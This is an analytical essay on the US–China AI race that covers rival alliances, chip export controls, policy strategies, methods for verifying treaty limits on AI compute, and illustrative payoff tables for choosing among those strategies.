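China and the United States are each trying to organise other countries around their own technology. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that promise to cooperate on secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

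These groups are far looser than Cold War alliances. India and the Emirates also belong to BRICS, a club of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. A Gulf state that wants American chips and Chinese trade has good reason to join both sides' organisations for as long as they allow it. The November rule on chip exports could make this harder if Washington began to demand that its partners keep Chinese customers out of their data centres.

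China makes its offer mainly to poorer countries. On 2 December a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China promotes open-source innovation and shares its advances to reduce the cost of modernising industry worldwide. She was describing a meeting between Premier Li Qiang and the heads of bodies such as the World Bank and the World Trade Organization (News, *China vows deeper global economic integration, common development*, 2026). Open models are a fairly weak way to build a bloc. A country that downloads a free Chinese model depends on China less than one that rents access to a model on Chinese servers, because China cannot withdraw the copy.

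European governments cooperate with Washington but do not simply follow it. In late 2026 American and EU officials held their first dialogue on China in more than two years, in Brussels. They compared their strategic assessments and promised to work more closely together, according to El Balad's *عقد الاجتماع الثامن للحوار الأمريكي الأوروبي حول الصين في بروكسل*.

The Netherlands shows how mixed the European position is. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, agreed to a joint statement with China that supports international rules for military AI and a role for the United Nations. He also opposed an American bill to tighten limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and said that the Netherlands decides its own export controls. The bill would affect ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines.

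But the Dutch are not neutral either. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* also describes a long dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. A court took management control away from the owner, and another ruling allowed court-appointed managers to look for outside investors. A country that resists both powers' demands over chips could help mediate between them.

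### How strong each sign is

The table shows which outcome each development points towards. "Strong" would mean a step that involves real sacrifice and that a government could not easily reverse, and nothing up to December 2026 quite meets this standard. "Moderate" means a government has made a real sacrifice but could still change course. "Weak" covers statements, promises without details, and events that only indirectly concern the United States and China.

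| Development | Sign of | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and other American politicians talk of winning | Dominance | Weak | The talk costs nothing, and policy does not always match it |
| The United States limits chip sales and remote access | Dominance | Moderate | Controls cost American companies sales, but Washington has loosened them before |
| China builds its own chips and orders few H200s | Polarisation | Moderate | China accepts worse chips now for independence later, though smuggling or renting could explain some of the low demand |
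| China restricts rare earth exports | Polarisation | Moderate | It puts real pressure on American industry, but the two sides are negotiating |
| The United States allows licensed H200 sales | Easing | Weak | The motive is partly commercial, and the best chips remain off limits |
| Xi warns of loss of control | Easing | Weak | Beijing still rejects calls to slow down |
| The governments agree on a dialogue and an incident channel | Easing | Weak to moderate | Senior officials have met, but the channel has no published definitions or starting date |
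| Bessent reports an understanding on military AI | Easing | Weak | It is unwritten and has no means of verification |
| AI agents enter a foreign government's system | Acute conflict | Weak | The victim was an American ally, but a similar breach in China could be mistaken for an attack |
| Drones damage data centres in the Gulf | Acute conflict | Weak | The strikes were part of a different war |
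| China and the United States set up rival AI groups | Polarisation | Weak | Membership is loose, and several countries work with both sides |
| The Netherlands resists American pressure over chip tools | Easing | Weak to moderate | It keeps the blocs from hardening, but Dutch policy could change under pressure |

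## Policy choices tested against each ending

A policy that makes one ending of an AI race less likely can make another more likely, as American limits on chip sales may do. Governments can seek a decisive lead, deny rivals chips and models, negotiate limits, build their own resilience, or strengthen countries outside the two leading powers. They can combine these strategies, though some conflict with each other.

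### Seeking a decisive lead

Aschenbrenner is the best-known advocate of a decisive lead, which the United States would gain by reaching superintelligence well before China. If the strategy works, US dominance becomes more likely, but so does war, because a rival that expects to lose its independence has a strong reason to fight. If it fails, the United States will have alarmed China without gaining power over it, making a long hostile balance more likely. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. If they are right, a bid for a decisive lead would create these dangers without making the United States dominant.

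Some people who expect one power to dominate want it to pause AI development once it does. They argue that rivalry is the main excuse for haste, and that the excuse disappears once no rival can catch up. Keeping the peace and preventing others from building superintelligence might require only large numbers of AI systems about as capable as skilled people. Such systems should be much easier to control than a superintelligence, so the winner could pause for decades while researchers learned how to go further safely.

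Pausing after winning is a sensible plan for a world that already has a dominant power, though most of its supporters would prefer an agreed pause much earlier. It does not make the race itself safer, because rivals could not rely on a promise to pause and would have the same reason to attack as before. The pause would also require AI systems to watch every country for forbidden projects, which would give whoever controlled those systems enormous power. The winning leaders would have just succeeded by building quickly, so many of them would want to continue.

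### Denying rivals chips and models

In early 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued strongly for denying China advanced chips. If China could not get millions of them, he said, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a time. They might then make the lead last by using AI to build better AI.

Denial makes American dominance more likely if chips remain the main constraint. It would weaken China but might also make it more desperate, so its effect on the risk of war is mixed. It also encourages sustained polarisation by pushing China to build its own chip industry. Vaynman and Volpe think export controls have been too weak to stop the two countries from moving towards rough parity. If they are right, the controls cause resentment while giving the United States little advantage.

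Controls meant to keep AI from terrorists could bring the United States and China closer, while controls the two countries aim at each other push them apart. Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit the spread of chips and models partly to keep powerful hacking and bioweapons tools away from terrorists, and China has the same interest. Fearon points out that the United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, both came to want fewer nuclear-armed states. He thinks the leading AI powers might cooperate in a similar way on AI-designed pathogens, but he expects this to be harder to police because the same biological research has great benefits.

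### Negotiating limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a detailed draft treaty. Countries would declare their large groups of AI chips and let inspectors continuously check how the chips were used. If inspectors could not be confident that certain chips were doing only permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

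If it worked, a treaty like this would make both preventive war and dominance less likely. Neither government would need to attack a project it knew had stopped. But leaders doubt that the other side would stop. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, who said he did not know whether to pause dangerous AI development, because China might carry on.

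Vaynman and Volpe think a treaty on AI in general is unworkable, because the technology is in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so an inspector would have to examine the inside of a system in detail to tell them apart, which would expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Nuclear inspections are easier to accept because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

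Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Armed forces might run it on separate hardware and isolated networks, or build in markers that civilian systems lack. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to large markets. Vaynman and Volpe compare this to rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way, but by the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the launchers stood above ground, so observers could tell them apart.

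A cartel could reduce mistakes in a crisis and make later limits on weapons easier. But it would not stop a civilian company from building a superintelligence, and a government could hide a military system by leaving the markers off.

### How verification would work

Inspectors would have to track new chips, find existing ones, monitor the declared data centres, and work out what the chips there were doing, and no single method does all of this.

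New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that key suppliers register their factories with a central verifier. Inspectors could then record each chip and track it to a declared data centre. This registry would show when chips disappeared on the way, but it would not cover chips sold before it began.

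The owner of a registered chip could still move it. To check its location, trusted servers at known places can send the chip a signal and time the reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this method as uninvasive and possible with existing technology, although exporters do not yet use it. The method can reveal that a chip is in the wrong place but cannot bring the chip back. Using the method for export controls first would test it before a treaty depended on it.

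#### Finding hidden sites

Chips that already exist are a harder problem. Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. But according to Koopmanschap and Barten, the large data centres it located housed only 15 per cent of the total. A government with inspectors and spies could find many more, since Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

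Satellites can help find large data centres, which need a lot of cooling equipment that is visible from above. They reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites can look like ordinary buildings. A million missing H100s could be split among 100 sites of that size, all near the limit of what satellites can detect.

Hidden sites are therefore the weakest point of any treaty based on chips, and the problem will grow if researchers learn to build dangerous AI with less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could still track new chips and supervise declared sites, but would eventually be unable to find all the hidden sites.

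#### Inspecting declared sites

Once a site is declared, inspectors can visit it and count the chips. A treaty would need to give them access to the data centre's existing security cameras or let them install their own, which would show whether anyone had added, removed or altered chips. Tamper-evident seals and enclosures could show whether someone had opened the equipment between visits. None of these measures can show what the chips are computing.

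That is a serious gap, because a company could declare that its chips were answering customers' questions while it used them to train a new model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a way to detect such training with a power meter outside the operator's control. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. This gives the site's electricity use a rhythm that it lacks when the chips are serving customers.

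In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1 per cent of honest cases. The most effective disguise hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples. But with a whole day of data, the method detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with the disguise took about 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing power.

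These results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data rather than readings from a real data centre. Other computing work with a similar pattern of power use can also set off the alarm. If inspectors tested 100 honest sites every day, even a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce more than 35 false alarms a year, and any of them could lead one state to accuse another of cheating.

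Inspectors could learn more from the data that passes between chips and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that would record this traffic in a way that two governments that distrust each other could both accept, but it is still only a design. Chips that measured and reported their own work would be better still. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty needs most, including such chips and mathematical proof of what a training run did, are still in research and development.

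| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | New chips that never reach a declared site | Chips sold earlier | Feasible now, because few factories make the chips, but no treaty requires it |
| Location checks by signal delay | A chip that is far from its declared location | What the chip is doing | Possible with existing technology, not yet in use for export controls |
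| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | Smaller sites, and the work inside any site | Already in use |
| Inspectors and cameras | Chips that someone adds, removes or alters | Undeclared sites, and training that looks like ordinary use | Familiar methods, but neither power admits the other's inspectors |
| Tamper-evident seals and enclosures | Interference between visits | Forbidden work on untouched equipment | Simple seals exist, but secure enclosures for AI chips are only proposals |
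| Power meters | The rhythm of large-scale training | Some disguised runs, and the purpose of the training | Tested in simulations |
| Network recorders and metering chips | Details of the work the chips do | Any site without the equipment | Designs and research projects |

Even with all of these tools, inspectors might know that a company had trained a large model without knowing how dangerous it was. Inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty had to distinguish two types of Soviet missile that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned, and they could do so by physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement exists for an AI system's potential to do harm.

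A ban on large training runs would leave researchers free to look for methods that need fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to verify limits on the research itself and acknowledges that publishing work on verification could help people evade the checks.

In 2026, two governments that agreed to admit inspectors could check whether each was keeping to a rough limit on very large, declared data centres. They could not confidently rule out smaller projects. The limit would still be useful if dangerous AI needed enormous sites, because a government that cheated would have to settle for a much smaller or slower project.

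### Building resilience

A government can also prepare for advanced AI without trying to win the race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the country to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop new defences as rivals' AI-enabled weapons change. An enemy that expects an attack to achieve little has less reason to make one. Frelinger and Mueller based the strategy on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

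In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also show restraint with its new capabilities, so that others did not expect it to subjugate them. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work. His plan therefore relies mainly on making society more resilient, through better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and plans to keep services running in a disaster. It also requires the United States to keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind.

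Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience could also be a competitive advantage. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. Companies are now adding AI agents to many such systems, but in one survey of firms that use AI, only about one in five had mature rules for governing autonomous agents. Jackson concludes that countries should compete for the benefits that remain after subtracting the harm from AI accidents and misuse.

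Suppose one country gets advanced AI two years before another. Each gets benefits worth 10 a year from it, but accidents cause losses of 6 a year for the leader and only 3 for the follower. The leader nets 4 a year and the follower 7, so the follower's total overtakes the leader's less than five years after the leader started. These numbers are invented, but they show how a country could get advanced AI later and still benefit more overall.

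This argument works only if the benefits of AI build up over years. If the winner could disarm its rivals within months, they would not have time to catch up. Resilience against attack would also do little to help if a superintelligence escaped human control.

Resilience probably makes war somewhat less likely, because it reduces what an attacker can gain. Karl Mueller notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that most resilience measures give a country little extra power to attack, so they should not alarm its rivals much. Defences against new weapons may be harder to tell from an ordinary military build-up. The defender also bears the costs up front, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. American companies own most of the targets and may resist paying for protection that slows them down. If nothing else changes, the likely result is a long rivalry in which both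 sides feel safer but remain hostile.

### Strengthening middle powers

Countries such as the Netherlands, Britain, Japan and India could monitor the two leading powers. They could supply inspectors, keep the chip registry, or investigate an incident that each side blames on the other. The United States and China might accept findings from an Indian laboratory that neither would accept from the other. But the monitors would need experts and equipment that most countries do not yet have.

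One proposal from supporters of a larger European role goes further and would put most of the world's most advanced computing power into a few secure sites under an international organisation. The organisation would at first make decisions much as the European Coal and Steel Community did when it pooled heavy industry in France, West Germany and four other countries in the 1950s. Mueller suggests that even a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing, if Beijing believed that the other members would restrain America.

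If the two powers did not join, middle powers could build their own advanced AI and become a third bloc. Dominance by one power would then be less likely, because another group could resist it. But the world would probably be more polarised, and the new bloc would be less useful as a neutral monitor. The effect on the risk of war is uncertain. The bloc would also need chips from the same few suppliers and years to catch up.

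The table compares the likely direction of each strategy's effects. These are judgements, since nobody has been able to test them.

| Strategy | Direct war | Dominance by one state | Lasting polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek a decisive lead | More likely if the rival fears for its survival | More likely | More likely if the bid fails |
| Deny chips and models | Mixed, because the rival is weaker but more desperate | More likely | More likely, as the rival builds its own industry |
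| Negotiate verified limits | Less likely if the checks work | Less likely | Calmer, but perhaps longer |
| Build resilience | Somewhat less likely | Little direct effect | Likely to continue |
| Strengthen middle powers | Less likely with monitors, uncertain with a third bloc | Less likely | More likely with a third bloc |

### Where the aims conflict

A large lead could persuade a rival that catching up is hopeless or that it must attack while it still can. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the United States go first and then copy its technology and apply it better. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, who defend MAIM in AI Frontiers, argue instead that other states could treat building superintelligence as an act of war. China's response depends largely on how it expects to live under American dominance. As its lead grows, the United States therefore needs more to reassure China but is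 less able to make believable promises.

A register of data centres would reassure a rival that it knew what existed, but it would also be a list of targets. The added danger would come mainly from listing smaller sites and details such as which power line feeds which building, since satellites can already find the largest sites. A neutral body could hold the sensitive details and tell each government only whether the totals were correct. Mazarr's advice to hide and disperse AI sites conflicts more directly with a treaty, because inspectors could not tell a site hidden for protection from one hidden for cheating.

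Advisers face a similar conflict, since telling leaders how powerful AI may become could prepare them for it or tempt them to attack. Mueller advises a leading country not to oversell AI's military potential when its rival feels insecure. He admits that the US government has less influence over beliefs about that potential than companies seeking investors do. Officials could at least separate what AI systems have done in tests from guesses about whether they could defeat a nuclear power.

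A truce that froze AI development while the United States was seven months ahead would require China to accept second place and countries with no advanced AI to accept dependence. China might therefore insist on catching up first, which would mean more racing before the truce. The two governments could agree to renegotiate after five years, but each might then spend the fifth year preparing to race again. A frozen rivalry would still be much better than a war, and weaker countries would accept a truce more easily if it spread the benefits of existing AI more widely.

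### Measures that help under every ending

Governments can act before settling these conflicts. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible American strategies and identifies some "no-regret steps" that could begin any of them. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for aims that people with opposing views could share, including enough stability among competing powers.

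Crisis channels can help in all three endings. In a long rivalry they help governments explain accidents, and during a war they give leaders a way to stop the fighting. If one country is becoming dominant, the others can use them to ask for terms before resorting to force. Governments can also lie over these channels, so they work best when each side can investigate attacks for itself. Mueller considers the ability to identify an attacker useful whatever else a country does.

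Requiring human control of nuclear launches reduces the risk that a computer error will start a war. This is valuable whether the world has one leading power or several, because a dominant state could still face nuclear-armed opponents. A country can adopt the rule on its own, although it may worry that a rival with an automated system could respond faster.

Companies should protect their model weights, the files that contain their trained models, under every ending as well. Better security keeps dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. It also makes agreements between states more useful, because a limit on training does little if anyone can steal the result. As a side effect, it helps the leader stay ahead by making theft harder.

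Stronger power grids, hospitals and communications would limit the damage from a war, a rogue AI system or an ordinary storm. Protecting these civilian services is also less provocative than hardening AI data centres.

Other measures depend on a particular forecast being right. Spending heavily to be first helps only if being first brings a lasting advantage and the rival does not fight. Chip controls and limits on large training runs become much less useful if researchers find ways to build dangerous AI with few chips. A third bloc is workable only if the race is slow, and a plan to pause after winning is relevant only if one side wins.

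### How the chance of war changes the choice

A government can compare strategies by estimating how its rival would respond. Suppose the United States does not know whether China would go to war rather than accept a decisive American lead. The next table shows invented payoffs to the United States for three strategies, with higher numbers being better.

| Strategy | China would accept an American lead | China would fight to prevent one |
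|---|---|---|
| Seek a decisive lead | 100 | −100 |
| Build resilience | 80 | −20 |
| Negotiate verified limits | 50 | 25 |

Seeking a lead brings the largest gain if China accepts it and a disaster if China fights. Resilience gives up some of that gain but provokes China less. Verified limits give up more, but they remove most of China's reason to attack. To find each policy's average payoff, the government multiplies each of the policy's numbers by the probability of its column and adds the results.

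| Chance that China would fight | Seek a decisive lead | Build resilience | Negotiate verified limits | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 70 | 47.5 | Seek a lead |
| 30% | 40 | 50 | 42.5 | Build resilience |
| 50% | 0 | 30 | 37.5 | Negotiate limits |

The best choice in this table depends on the chance that China would fight if the United States sought a decisive lead, and it changes at 20 per cent and again at 40 per cent. Two advisers who agree about everything the United States wants could therefore recommend different strategies because one puts that chance at 15 per cent and the other at 25. Forecasts of war between the two countries do not provide this figure, because they average over the different policies the United States may follow.

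A government that could not estimate the probability might instead compare how much it could lose by choosing wrongly. If it sought a lead and China fought, it would be 125 worse off than if it had negotiated limits. Resilience is narrowly the most cautious choice on this test, since its largest such loss is 45, compared with 50 for negotiated limits.

The best policy could depend on the quality of verification. Suppose the checks were so poor that China could cheat, and negotiated limits were worth −25 instead of 25 in the column where China would fight. Resilience would then be better than negotiated limits however likely China was to fight an American bid for dominance. On these figures, better inspection tools are worth paying for even before either government wants a treaty, because without them negotiation is never the best choice.
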